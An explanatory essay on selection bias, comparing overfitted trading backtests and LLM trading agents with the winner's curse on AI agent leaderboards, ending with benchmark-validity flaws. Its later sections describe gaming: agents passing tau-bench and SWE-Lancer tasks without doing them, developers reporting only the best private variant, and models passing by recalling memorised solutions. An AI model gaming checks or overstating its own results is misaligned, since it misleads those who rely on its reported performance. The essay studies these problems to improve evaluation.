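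Professional strategies also lost much of their backtested performance. Suhonen, Lennkh and Perez studied 215 strategies that 17 investment banks had developed and promoted. These strategies follow fixed rules to earn returns from a known source, such as differences in interest rates between currencies. The backtests covered 10.7 years on average and the live records 4.6 years. According to Alpha Architect's *Quantifying Backtest Overfitting in Alternative Beta Strategies* (2018), a summary of the study, the median Sharpe ratio fell by 73%. Only 18 strategies did as well live as in the backtest, and 65 had a negative live ratio. Halving the backtested Sharpe ratio, a rule of thumb, would have overestimated the live ratio for most of the strategies.

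The Sharpe ratios of the most complex strategies fell by over 30 percentage points more than those of the simplest. Overfitting would explain this, because a complex strategy has more variants to try. But the 73% figure doesn't measure overfitting alone, because the live strategies also faced competitors and changing markets. Many of them also ran during the same years, so one bad period could have hurt a large number at once.

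### Separating luck from competition

Academic research offers a way to separate these causes, because a researcher's data end some time before other investors can read about the result. In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, McLean and Pontiff used this gap to examine 97 predictors of share returns, such as company size, from 80 studies. For each predictor, they simulated buying the fifth of shares with the highest predicted returns and betting against the fifth with the lowest.

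| Period | Average length | Average monthly return | Decline from original sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original sample | 323 months | 0.582% | |
| After the sample, before publication | 56 months | 0.402% | 26% |
| After publication | 156 months | 0.264% | 58% |

The declines come from a regression that compares each predictor with its own earlier returns, so they differ slightly from declines calculated from the averages.

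If a predictor looked good only by luck, its returns should vanish as soon as the original sample ends, so the 26% decline before publication includes the whole effect of selection bias. It may also include the effect of a few investors trading on early drafts, which makes 26% an upper bound on the statistical bias. The 58% decline doesn't bound the bias in the same way, because after publication many more investors can buy the favoured shares and push up their prices, which removes a real opportunity.

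McLean and Pontiff attribute at least 32 percentage points of the decline to this competition. As evidence, they found that trading in the affected shares rose after publication, and that returns held up better for shares that were costly or risky to trade, such as those that rarely change hands.

Chen and Zimmermann (2022) point out in *Publication Bias in Asset Pricing Research* that the 26% bound has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, so the true figure could be anywhere from almost nothing to 46%.

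Luck and competition are also hard to separate in later research. *Why and how systematic strategies decay* found that a predictor's publication year explained 30% of the variation in how far its Sharpe ratio fell. Newer predictors lost more. Recent researchers may have searched the same data harder, or more money may have been ready to exploit what they found. The number of operations needed to calculate a predictor also helped explain the decline, which matches the result for complex bank strategies.

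The comparison with AI agents depends heavily on whether luck or competition caused a loss, though the distinction makes little difference to an investor. Publishing a coding agent's benchmark score does not make bugs harder to fix, so only the part of the decline that comes from selection has a direct counterpart in agent evaluation.

### Are most published findings false?

Economists disagree about how large that part is. Harvey and colleagues concluded that most claimed findings in financial economics are probably false, and Hou, Xue and Zhang later reported that most published return patterns fail to replicate. Chen and Zimmermann argue that nearly all the predictors replicate and that selection bias is modest, and Jensen, Kelly and Pedersen reach a similar conclusion.

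Chen and Zimmermann rebuilt 207 predictors from 140 papers, following the original methods. On average, the rebuilt predictors' t-statistics matched the published ones. Of the 207, 183 had a t-statistic above 2 and 74 had one above 4. A researcher testing worthless predictors would need about 16,000 attempts to expect a single result above 4, so unpublished failures are unlikely to explain 74 such results.

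To estimate how much luck inflated the published results, they treat each t-statistic *t* as the sum of a true value θ and random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Across all the ideas that researchers try, θ averages zero and has a standard deviation of σ. The best estimate of the true value is then

E[θ | *t*] = *t* × σ²/(1 + σ²)

If σ is small, most ideas are nearly worthless and a high *t* is mostly luck. But the published t-statistics are so large and so spread out that σ must be about 3. The best estimate of the true value is therefore 0.9*t*, so luck accounts for about 10% of the average published result. In more elaborate models, including the one by Jensen, Kelly and Pedersen, the share is between 10% and 15%.

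Chen and Zimmermann then applied the same calculation to Harvey and colleagues' own model, which implied that luck accounted for 13% of published results and that only about 6% of published predictors were false. Harvey and colleagues had recommended a t-statistic of 3 partly because they wanted no more than 1% of discoveries to be false. Allowing 5%, as is common in other sciences, would lower the threshold to 2.3. In a simulation of their model, 81% of the predictors that pass the conventional test but fall short of 3 are genuine.

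The dispute with Hou, Xue and Zhang is largely about what counts as a replication. They gave less weight to the shares of very small companies and tested many trading strategies that the original papers had not shown to work. By Chen and Zimmermann's count, the original papers had shown clear significance for only about 26% of the strategies Hou, Xue and Zhang tested. The replication's weak results still matter to a large investor, who cannot easily trade tiny companies' shares, but they are poor evidence that the original researchers were fooled by luck.

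The two sides are therefore mostly measuring different things. Harvey and colleagues ask how many findings meet a demanding standard of proof, and Hou, Xue and Zhang ask how many work in shares that are easy to trade. Chen and Zimmermann ask how much of the average published return was luck. The two sides do disagree about how many worthless ideas researchers tried and never published. Harvey and colleagues' model includes a large group of ideas with no value, whereas in Chen and Zimmermann's model ideas range smoothly from bad to good.

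Evidence from outside the journals favours the smooth range. Yan and Zheng generated 18,113 strategies mechanically from accounting data, without any theory. About 30% had a t-statistic above 2 in either direction, compared with the 5% expected if all were worthless. Chen and Zimmermann have the stronger case on the narrow question of luck in published predictors of share returns. They warn that this field may be unusual, because its data are widely available and its methods are standardised. Attempts to predict the market as a whole have replicated poorly.

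Their formula also helps explain why selection bias can be modest in journals and severe elsewhere. Shorter histories have larger standard errors, and because σ² is measured relative to those errors, it shrinks in proportion to the length of the history. The published predictors had about 27 years of data on average. If researchers had tested the same ideas on a single year, σ² would be about a third instead of 9, and luck would account for 75% of the average result. The banks' strategies had 10.7 years on average, and with that much data luck would account for 22%, so short backtests alone can't explain the banks' 73% loss. Weaker ideas, competition and changing markets must have contributed.

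### Look-ahead, missing failures and trading costs

Neither the deflated Sharpe ratio nor a longer history helps when the simulated trader has an advantage that no real trader would have.

Look-ahead bias arises when a backtest uses information that was not yet available when the trade was made. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, tested a rule that buys a share for one day after good earnings news and bets against it after bad news. Many backtests match headlines to prices by date, so they can trade at the 16:00 closing price on a headline published at 16:05. With this matching, the rule earned 0.32% per trade. When Wang released each headline at its actual publication time and traded at the next morning's opening price, the rule lost 0.067% per trade. Headlines published after the close accounted for the difference.

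Survivorship bias arises when a backtest leaves out companies that failed. A researcher who downloads today's list of large companies and tests a strategy on their past prices excludes every firm that went bankrupt or shrank. Wang's benchmark uses 56 companies that are large today. An investor who put equal amounts into all of them would have made 40.1% in 2020, compared with 17.2% for a fund tracking the S&P 500 index. A strategy that picked from that list at random would therefore, on average, have beaten the index and appeared skilful. Elton and colleagues put the effect at 0.9% a year for mutual funds, and *Toward Reliable Evaluation of LLM-Based Financial Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes it as larger for individual shares.

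Trading costs, which include commissions and the gap between buying and selling prices, are small on a single trade, but a strategy that trades daily pays them about 250 times a year. If buying and selling a position costs 0.1% to 0.2% of its value, a strategy that replaces its whole portfolio every day loses roughly 25 to 50 percentage points of return a year. *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a reproduction of the trading system TradingAgents in which the Sharpe ratio fell from 0.43 to 0.22 once costs were included.

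### When the trader is a language model

A language-model trading agent puts prices and news into a prompt, uses the model to choose what to buy and sell, and sends the orders to a broker or a simulator. Developers can overfit its prompts and settings to past data, just as they can overfit the settings of a moving-average rule. The model also adds a form of look-ahead bias that careful timestamps cannot remove. If its training text includes the test period, its choices may reflect information about which shares went up.

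Wang measured this by asking the model GPT-5.6 Luna how individual shares had moved over 20-day periods in 2022, without giving it any data. It got the direction right 75% of the time, while always guessing the more common direction would have been right 53% of the time. The correlation between its ranking of the moves and the true ranking was 0.69. For periods after its training data ended, the correlation fell to 0.25, which is compatible with no knowledge of the moves. *Profit Mirage (2025)* is named after backtested profits of this kind, and introduces a benchmark for detecting leaked information and a method for making agents less dependent on it.

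*Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2025) was an early test of whether the agents' published profits would last. Their backtesting system, FINSABER, includes delisted companies and charges commissions. They used it to re-run FinMem, an agent that stores past events in layers of memory, over the six months from October 2022 to April 2023 for which its developers had reported good results. The table gives the total return on each share.

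| Share | FinMem, as first reported | Re-run with GPT-4o-mini | Re-run with GPT-4o | Buy-and-hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | 61.8% | 19.9% | 5.3% | −20.5% |
| Netflix | 36.4% | 32.5% | 16.2% | 43.1% |
| Amazon | 4.9% | 2.8% | −20.1% | −13.3% |
| Microsoft | 23.3% | −7.1% | 12.8% | 21.2% |

All eight re-runs earned less than the developers had reported. The gap between the two models is often as large as the gap between the agent and buy-and-hold, so six months of trading four stocks is weak evidence for or against the agent's skill.

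FINSABER's longer tests cover 2004 to 2024. On five shares chosen at random for each period, buying and holding earned 6.7% a year, while FinMem lost 0.1% and another agent, FinAgent, earned 4.5%. On shares that had recently risen, FinAgent earned 14.0% a year against 9.9% for buy-and-hold, but its Sharpe ratio was lower (0.10 against 0.38). These figures are averages over many shares and periods, so a few very large gains can raise the average return without raising the average Sharpe ratio much. The models' training text covered most of those two decades, which should have helped them, so their poor results are more convincing than good ones would have been.

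Most published tests of trading agents are weaker than this. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) first examined 19 studies. Two described how they had divided their data by time, one reported its trading costs, and one explained how it had chosen shares and handled failed companies. An October 2026 revision added 61 studies, and 75% to 79% of these reported each item. The two groups are not directly comparable as a measure of progress, because the team found the new studies through a different search and checked them less thoroughly.

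Zhang's preregistered audit, *Short Windows, Unmodelled Costs, Unknown Cutoffs* (2026), covered a larger collection, in which 75 papers had tested a trading strategy. Of these, 51% deducted no costs, and the median test lasted 12 months. In 51 papers, the model's training data might have overlapped with the test period, and only one of these adequately controlled for it. Only seven papers corrected for the number of strategies tried. Another 23 reported a number of trials, but 13 of them were counting repeated runs of the same configuration, which measure random variation and not how many strategies were tried. Language models coded the papers, although a script checked that every supporting quotation was real.

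Xu and colleagues reviewed 18 trading-agent studies and found that FinMem's developers had chosen its risk setting by comparing returns during the test period. The developers then ran the winning configuration five times, but repeated runs cannot correct for that selection.

### Live tests and the newest replays

Trading in real time rules out both look-ahead and memorization, because the outcome does not exist yet. Zhang found only six papers that had done this. *When Agents Trade* (Qian, Peng and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark in which agents trade live in several markets. Another benchmark, LiveTradeBench, ran for 50 trading days, a fifth of a year, so an annualized Sharpe ratio measured over that period has a standard error of about 2.2. An agent would need a ratio of about 4.5 to be clearly distinguishable from one with no skill. Newer models also can't be tested live on the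 same 50 days.

The alternative is a replay of past markets that releases each piece of information only when it became public. Wang ran six small and mid-size models through replays of three periods, for 91 runs in total. In some runs, Wang hid company names and dates to make the period harder for the models to recognise. The table gives the range of the six models' average returns in those runs.

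| Period | Trading days | Agents | S&P 500 fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to November 2026 | 217 | −0.6% to 8.1% | 12.1% |
| 2022, a falling market | 251 | −8.4% to 1.4% | −18.6% |
| 2020, a crash and recovery | 253 | 0.9% to 25.4% | 17.2% |

The agents' smaller losses in 2022 came mainly from holding a lot of cash. On an average day that year, they had only 44% of their money in shares. To separate skill in choosing shares from such effects, Wang calculated what each run would have earned from its exposure to the market and to broad styles of investing, such as favouring fast-growing companies. The rest of the return, called alpha, could reflect that skill. None of the 91 runs had a statistically significant alpha.

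An advantage would have had to be around 14% a year to be detectable in a single run, because the standard error of a run's alpha was about 7.2% a year. The average alpha across all the runs is more informative. It was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%, so a useful advantage in these models is unlikely.

A simple trend-following rule earned 19.0% in 2026, more than any model's average. But it was the best of five simple rules that Wang tested, and the other four earned between −6.5% and 4.9%, so its result is also subject to selection bias.

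Wang also tested whether the agents benefited from reading the news, which is the main reason to use a language model for trading. Two of the models traded the same periods again, once without headlines and once with each company's headlines attached to a different company. Removing the headlines lowered the total return by an average of 0.3 percentage points and scrambling them lowered it by 2.2 points, but neither difference was distinguishable from zero.

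## Does choosing the top score mislead on agent leaderboards too?

Suppose a developer tests 20 configurations of a coding agent on the same 500 tasks, and each would solve exactly 78% of such tasks in the long run. Each score has a standard error of 1.85 percentage points. The highest of 20 independent scores is, on average, about 1.9 standard errors above the mean, so the winner should score about 81.5%, with luck accounting for the extra 3.5 points. Economists call this selection bias the winner's curse, a term from auctions for oil leases, where the winning bidder was often the one who had most overestimated the amount of oil.

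Treating the 20 scores as independent exaggerates the problem, because all the configurations attempt the same tasks and tend to fail on the same hard ones. If the benchmark happens to contain many hard tasks, all 20 scores fall together, so only the luck that configurations don't share affects which one wins. If the errors have a correlation of ρ, the overstatement is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). For a correlation of 0.8, this factor is 0.45, which leaves an overstatement of a little over 1.5 points. At that correlation, two configurations would get different results on about 34 of the 500 tasks, compared with 172 if they were independent.

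Language models make similar mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three models on 568 forecasting questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more similar among accurate models and among models from the same developer, so the configurations that one team tries probably make very similar errors.

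Agents' results also vary by chance from one run to the next, and this part of the luck is not shared between agents. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three open models on SWE-bench Verified with two scaffolds and two randomness settings, repeating each configuration ten times. The highest and lowest of the ten scores were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart, depending on the configuration. Setting the models' randomness to zero did not remove the variation, because small numerical differences in the computation still led to different choices early in an attempt, and then to different solutions.

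One of these models, Devstral-2, averaged 63.5% with the simpler scaffold, and its runs had a standard deviation of 1.1 points. This implies a correlation of only about 0.74 between two runs of the same configuration, compared with about 0.5 for another model, DeepSWE-preview. Two different configurations would normally be less correlated than two runs of the same one, so a correlation of 0.8 is probably too high for models like these when developers run each configuration once. Luck can raise a developer's score even if they change nothing. The best of Devstral-2's ten runs scored 65.0%, 1.5 points above its average.

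### Correcting a leaderboard for luck

In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu and colleagues estimate the winner's curse on real leaderboards. Nobody knows the entries' true success rates, so they use the benchmark's own tasks as a stand-in for all the tasks it might have contained, and recreate the leaderboard many times:

1. Make a table with a row for each task and a column for each entry, and fill in the results.
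2. Draw *m* tasks at random, allowing repeats. For SWE-bench Verified, *m* is 268 of the 500.
3. Find the entry with the highest score on the drawn tasks, and subtract its score on all 500 tasks. The difference shows how much the draw flattered the winner.
4. Repeat this 5,000 times and average the differences.
5. Multiply the average by √(*m*/500), because 268 tasks give noisier scores than 500, and subtract the result from the top score.

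Each draw keeps all the entries' results on a task together, so the method accounts for their correlation. Drawing fewer than 500 tasks matters when agents have similar scores. If two agents are equally good but one leads by a point through luck, drawing all 500 would treat that point as a real advantage and make the correction too small. A smaller draw adds enough noise to hide such a gap, but it can also hide part of a real one. In a simulation where one agent was truly 10 points better than its rival, the winner's score needed almost no correction, but the method still subtracted 0.18 points.

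Xu and colleagues applied the method to 14 benchmarks, including these:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Entries | Top score | Correction, in points | Entries in the leading tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | 500 | 173 | 79.2% | 0.90 | 13 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual (coding) | 300 | 14 | 72.7% | 1.50 | 9 |
| Tau2 Airline (customer service) | 50 | 7 | 69.0% | 3.07 | 5 |
| Tau2 Telecom (customer service) | 114 | 7 | 98.3% | 0.18 | 1 |
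| LiveBench (following instructions) | 50 | 81 | 86.8% | 3.86 | 19 |
| WildBench (chat) | 988 | 63 | 79.8% | 0.09 | 2 |

The corrections ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points overall, but both extremes come from tests of chatbots' answers. On the eight agent benchmarks, they ranged from 0.18 to 3.07. The largest corrections were on benchmarks with only 50 tasks.

The correction of 0.9 points for SWE-bench Verified is probably too small. Xu and colleagues also divided its tasks into random halves and chose the best entry on one half, and its score was on average 1.96 points lower on the other half. Because selection bias shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, this implies a bias of about 1.4 points on the full benchmark. The winner's score was also 1.4 points too high in a simulation designed to resemble the leaderboard, in which they knew the true success rates. Of the six values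 of *m* they tried, their default gave the smallest correction.

The order of the entries is even less certain than their scores. The two tied leaders of SWE-bench Verified came first in 31% and 29% of the draws, and the third-place entry came first in 26%. Xu and colleagues find the range of ranks that covers 80% of the draws for each entry, then group entries into tiers whose ranges share a rank. The leading tier contains 13 of the 173 entries, or 24 if the ranges cover 95% of the draws.

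The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times during 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than the 0.9-point correction. A rise that small is not enough to show that the new leader is better than the old one. Some of the seven may still have been real improvements, because the previous record was also the best of many entries and luck had inflated it too. Some of the luck also cancels when two agents attempt the same tasks.

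### Private variants

The correction uses only the entries on the leaderboard, so it misses configurations that developers tried but never submitted. Singh, Nan and colleagues investigated this problem on the website Chatbot Arena in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025). Visitors to the site enter a prompt, compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings, and a 100-point lead corresponds to winning about 64% of votes.

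Singh and colleagues found that some companies were testing many private variants of a model at once and could choose to publish only the best result. Meta had 27 private variants on the site in the weeks before it released its Llama 4 models. The researchers, several of whom work for Cohere, a competitor on the leaderboard, then submitted two identical copies of one of Cohere's models. The copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them.

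LMArena, which operates the site, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It pointed out that the two ratings had overlapping margins of error of about 20 points, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is true, but a developer can exploit this noise by publishing the higher of two ratings.

The two sides also disagree about the size of the advantage. Singh and colleagues simulated gains of about 100 points from testing ten variants. LMArena replied that the simulated gain depended on how much the researchers assumed the variants differed in quality. It put the real effect of selection at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which is the difference between winning 50% and 51.6% of votes. The formula for the expected maximum gives a similar figure, about 14 points, for the best of 50 equally good variants with 3,000 votes each. LMArena's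 estimate of the advantage from luck is therefore better supported.

Testing variants that differ can bring a larger gain. When Singh and colleagues submitted two different versions of a larger model, the ratings were 1059 and 1097. Part of such a gap may be a real difference in how much voters like the answers, and LMArena considers it a benefit if private testing helps developers find their best model. The effect of luck also shrinks on Chatbot Arena, because new votes keep arriving after the developer chooses a variant. LMArena promised that if a developer tests more than ten variants in parallel, it will label the rating as provisional until it has 2,000 fresh votes.

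SWE-bench Verified has no such correction, because its 500 tasks stay the same. An agent that was lucky on those tasks keeps its inflated score. Developers can also run the tasks on their own computers, so nobody else knows how many variants they tried. Singh and colleagues mainly recommend that the operator publish the result of every variant, but this works only when developers have to use the operator's system.

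### Which differences in rank are real?

Even without hidden trials, a higher rank may not mean a better agent. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (Huang, 2026) examined all 45 pairs among the top ten entries on SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark's tasks come unevenly from 12 projects, so Huang recalculated the scores with each project weighted equally. A pair had a clear winner if the 95% interval for the difference in scores excluded zero and the difference was at least two points.

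Only five of the 45 pairs had a clear winner however the projects were weighted. For one more pair, the conclusion depended on the weighting, and the other 39 were too close to call. With 45 comparisons, some pairs can appear to have a clear winner by chance. After Huang corrected for this, no pair had a clear winner.

Huang's method separates so few pairs partly because it weights projects equally. A project with a handful of tasks counts as much as Django, which supplies nearly half of the tasks, and this makes the scores noisier. The two-point rule also excludes small differences even if they are real. Still, the reweighting shows how much rank depends on the mix of tasks. An entry with 78.8% on the original mix moved ahead of one with 79.2%, and one entry's score on the full leaderboard moved by 12 points.

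The way developers run the agent can matter much more than luck. On tau2-bench, which simulates customer service, scores were about 18 to 20 points higher when a task counted as solved if any of four attempts succeeded than when the agent had only one attempt. Huang also found that OpenAI's o4-mini scored from 42.1% to 98.9% on the telecom tasks across four ways of running the test. A developer who tries several of these and reports the best score has chosen among trials, even if the agent never changed.

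### Applying the probability of backtest overfitting

A developer who has kept the results of every configuration can also check how reliable the choice was. The probability of backtest overfitting (PBO) can be calculated for agents from a table with a row for each task and a column for each configuration. The tasks are split in half in many different ways, and PBO is the share of splits in which the configuration that scores best on one half falls below the median on the other.

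Benchmark tasks have no order in time, so the developer can split them into random halves instead of blocks. But bugs from the same project are related, so keeping all of a project's tasks in the same half shows whether a configuration chosen on some projects also does well on others.

For the 20 equally good configurations in the opening example, the PBO would average 50%. The PBO depends only on ranks, so it doesn't measure how much the winner's score is overstated. Entries on a public leaderboard differ so much that the winner on one half of the tasks will rarely rank below the median on the other half, but its score can still be a point or two too high. A developer should also report how far the winner's score drops from one half to the other, as Xu and colleagues did.

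Both measures detect luck in selection, but they cannot detect a change in the mix of tasks, because both halves come from the same benchmark. An agent chosen for its skill with Python bugs could have a PBO of zero and still be a poor choice for a company whose software is written in Java. Neither measure would detect memorised solutions either, because these would raise the scores on both halves.

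### The contrary evidence from Kaggle

Machine-learning researchers have often found that people who use the same test data thousands of times fit its noise much less than theory suggests. The best evidence comes from Kaggle, a website that hosts competitions to predict things such as which photographs contain a dog. Participants send in predictions for all the test examples. Kaggle shows them their score on a public part during the competition and uses a private part only once, for the final ranking. If participants were fitting the noise in the public part, their private scores would be lower than their public ones.

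*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared public and private scores in 120 competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. It found few signs of overfitting. Even among the best submissions, any effect was typically below one percentage point of accuracy. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) also found that the two scores generally rise together, though with considerable variation.

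One exception was a competition to detect signs of the Higgs boson in particle physics data, which drew close to 2,000 people. According to *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020), the team in first place on the public ranking had tuned its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score, and it finished eighth. Most of the exceptions that Roelofs and colleagues identified had test sets that were very small or were not split randomly into public and private parts. In one, the test data came from seven people's brains, and the organisers split it by person, so the two parts were different kinds of data.

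*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) offers an explanation for the general pattern: when models make the same mistakes, a developer has fewer separate chances to get a high score by luck. The paper compared 66 models that classify images from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with 62% if their mistakes had been independent, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.6.

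They also calculated how many models researchers could test on ImageNet's 50,000 images and still be 95% sure that every score was within one percentage point of the model's true accuracy. The standard calculation gives about 257,000 for models of typical accuracy, provided nobody designs a model in response to earlier scores. Accounting for the models' similarity multiplies this by about four. Similarity also seems to be increasing, since *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that language models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. This makes using one model to check another less reliable, but it reduces selection bias.

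This evidence is a good reason not to assume that heavy use makes every benchmark worthless, but it is less reassuring about agent benchmarks, because most of the protection on ImageNet comes from the number of images. With 500 tasks, even a single configuration with a true success rate of 78% has only about a 41% chance of scoring within one point of that rate. Roelofs and colleagues give the size of 32 Kaggle competitions scored by accuracy, and 24 of them had more than 1,000 public test examples. Agent benchmarks, with 50 to 500 tasks, are closer in size to the exceptions than to the typical competition.

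### Leaderboards that reveal less

Another remedy is to give developers less information to overfit to. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, propose a leaderboard that reports a new score only if it beats the developer's previous best by more than a step the organiser chooses, such as two points. Otherwise the developer sees the old score again. The leaderboard also rounds each new score it reports to the nearest step.

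The Ladder hides small gains, so a developer cannot tune an agent to the test one lucky change at a time. It also limits how often the published score can change, since a score between 0% and 100% can rise by two points at most 50 times. In the worst case, the error on an ordinary leaderboard grows with the square root of the number of submissions, while the Ladder's error grows far more slowly, with the cube root of the logarithm of that number.

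Blum and Hardt tested the Ladder with a deliberate attack on the leaderboard. Kaggle's scoring quickly became inaccurate as submissions increased, but the Ladder's bias stayed small. On genuine submissions from a Kaggle competition with little overfitting, the Ladder's rankings did not differ significantly from Kaggle's, so its protection had little downside.

The Ladder is less useful for small benchmarks. Ignoring constant factors, its worst-case error for 100 submissions on 500 tasks is about 21 points. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports a weakness in the Ladder that leads to severe overfitting when the test set is small. A two-point step would also have delayed recognition of most of 2025's records on SWE-bench Verified, where the median record raised the top score by 0.8 points.

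The reusable hold-out, which Dwork and colleagues proposed in 2015, protects the test data by adding noise. The developer works with one set of data and the organiser keeps another. When an agent scores about the same on both, the organiser confirms the developer's figure. When the scores differ, the organiser reports the hold-out score with some noise added. The developer learns that the agent has overfitted, but doesn't learn enough about the hidden tasks to fit the agent to them too. Mania and colleagues note that, in the worst case, an organiser using such methods can answer quadratically more questions than with an ordinary hold-out. If an ordinary hold-out were safe for 20 questions, the reusable one would be safe for something on the order of 400.

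Both methods require the organiser to keep the test secret and do the scoring, so they cannot protect SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks and tests anyone can download. They suit a private benchmark run by an outside evaluator, or a company that wants to stop its own engineers from tuning an agent to the final test.

### When selection bias matters

If all the configurations again have a true success rate of 78%, and their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the winner's score should be too high by about the number of points shown below.

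| Configurations tried | 50 tasks | 500 tasks | 5,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.0 | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 4.9 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 6.6 | 2.1 | 0.7 |

The number of tasks affects the top score's overstatement more than the number of configurations does. Trying ten times as many configurations raises the overstatement by about 60%, but using a tenth as many tasks more than triples it. Xu and colleagues estimate that SWE-bench Verified would need about 2,500 tasks to reduce the winner's expected overstatement to half a point.

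The top score also misleads more when the agents' true success rates are close. Xu and colleagues simulated two agents with independent results on 500 tasks. When their true success rates were half a percentage point apart, the winner's score was too high by 1.2 points on average, and the worse agent won 43% of the time. When they were ten points apart, the expected overstatement was less than a hundredth of a point.

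Selection bias is therefore a serious concern when a company chooses between agents whose scores differ by one or two points, especially on a small benchmark or after many unreported trials. It is also a concern when a score barely clears the threshold for release. Choosing the wrong agent does little harm in itself when the two are almost equally good. The greater danger is that the company relies on a success rate that the agent won't reach in use.

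Luck cannot explain the large gains of recent years. For example, scores rose from about 2% on SWE-bench in 2023 to 79% on the Verified subset by early 2026, and OpenAI reported a roughly tenfold improvement for GPT-4 with a better scaffold. Trading strategies rarely have an advantage this clear. A large benchmark gain may still come from something other than skill, such as memorised solutions, but correcting for the number of trials would not reveal this.

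Bjarnason and colleagues found that DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks with its usual randomness setting and 20.4% with the setting at zero. The standard deviation between runs was only about one percentage point, so the setting clearly mattered. For Devstral-2, the averages at the two settings were 63.5% and 63.8%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance with ten runs at each setting.

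### What developers should disclose

Readers can judge selection bias only if they know how the developer arrived at the published score. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology*, reviewed 257 papers about problems in evaluating language systems and found that only 24 dealt with reporting. One concern in those papers is that when a score is reported alone, readers can be left unaware of how much effort developers put into tuning.

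Developers should first disclose how many configurations they tried, including abandoned prompts, tools and settings. Task-by-task results for every configuration would be better, because anyone could then measure how similar the configurations were, estimate how much the winner's score was overstated and calculate the PBO. Producing these results takes no extra work, since developers already needed them to choose a winner.

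Developers should also state how many times they ran each task and how they combined the results. With one of its scaffolds, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and only 15.5% in all five. The 52.9% figure is correct, but it would badly mislead a company that needs an agent to work reliably on the first attempt. In an example from *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on business software, two models had the same best score of 0.80, but one could not reproduce it.

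Running each task several times also makes small differences easier to detect. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a developer needs about nine runs of each configuration for an 80% chance of detecting a true two-point difference on a fixed set of tasks. Extra runs do not remove the luck in which tasks the benchmark includes.

Finally, developers should report how they chose the winner and whether they settled on that rule before seeing the results. Different rules, such as choosing the highest score, the cheapest agent above 75% or the best of five attempts, can produce different winners. A developer with 500 private tasks could decide in advance to pick the highest average score, then run 20 configurations three times each on 300 of the tasks. It could then test the winner once on the other 200. That final score would be free of selection bias, but with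 a success rate of 78% its standard error would be 2.9 percentage points, compared with 1.85 for a single run on all 500 tasks.

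## When does a high benchmark score not mean the agent did the task?

More tasks, repeated runs and a fresh hold-out set reduce the effect of luck on a score, but some scoring errors recur in every run. τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, includes requests that the agent should refuse, such as a request to change a non-refundable ticket. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that an agent that returned only empty responses passed these tasks, because it never changed a ticket. It scored 38% on the airline tasks, and would score the same in every run, while an agent that used GPT-4o scored 35%.

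Zhu and colleagues set two conditions for a trustworthy score. Task validity means an agent can complete a task if and only if it has the ability the benchmark aims to measure. τ-bench failed this condition because an agent can leave a ticket unchanged without knowing the airline's rules. Outcome validity means the grader passes an attempt if and only if the agent completed the task. A coding benchmark fails this condition when its tests accept an incorrect fix.

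"Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks" turns two conditions, task validity and outcome validity, into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist and applies it to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and all ten had shortcomings in how they reported results. On SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, an agent could score 100% without completing any of them. KernelBench, which tests code for graphics processors, overstated agents' success by 31 percentage points because its randomly generated inputs missed many errors.

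Many items on the checklist are simple precautions, such as resetting the environment between tasks, preventing the agent from accessing the answers, and confirming that a known correct solution passes. When Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, they reduced how much it overstated agents' success by 33 points.

### Answers seen in training

A model that read a task's solution during training may pass without working anything out, much as a trading strategy can look profitable in a backtest that uses look-ahead information. This was one of two reasons OpenAI gave in February 2026 for no longer reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark it had helped create.

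OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a test for memorised answers, in which GPT-5 questioned three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every task. GPT-5 could change its approach over 15 turns. For some tasks, all three models reproduced the original human repair or exact details of the problem description. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's identification number. Because GPT-5 had the answers, OpenAI used another model to check that it had not revealed too much.

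OpenAI first noticed the problem when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a setting called `edit_only`, which the problem description did not specify. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that Django had introduced this setting around version 4.1. Some of the 31 successes may have been good guesses, but together they are worth 6.2 points on a 500-task benchmark, while luck adds only about a point to the top score on the leaderboard.

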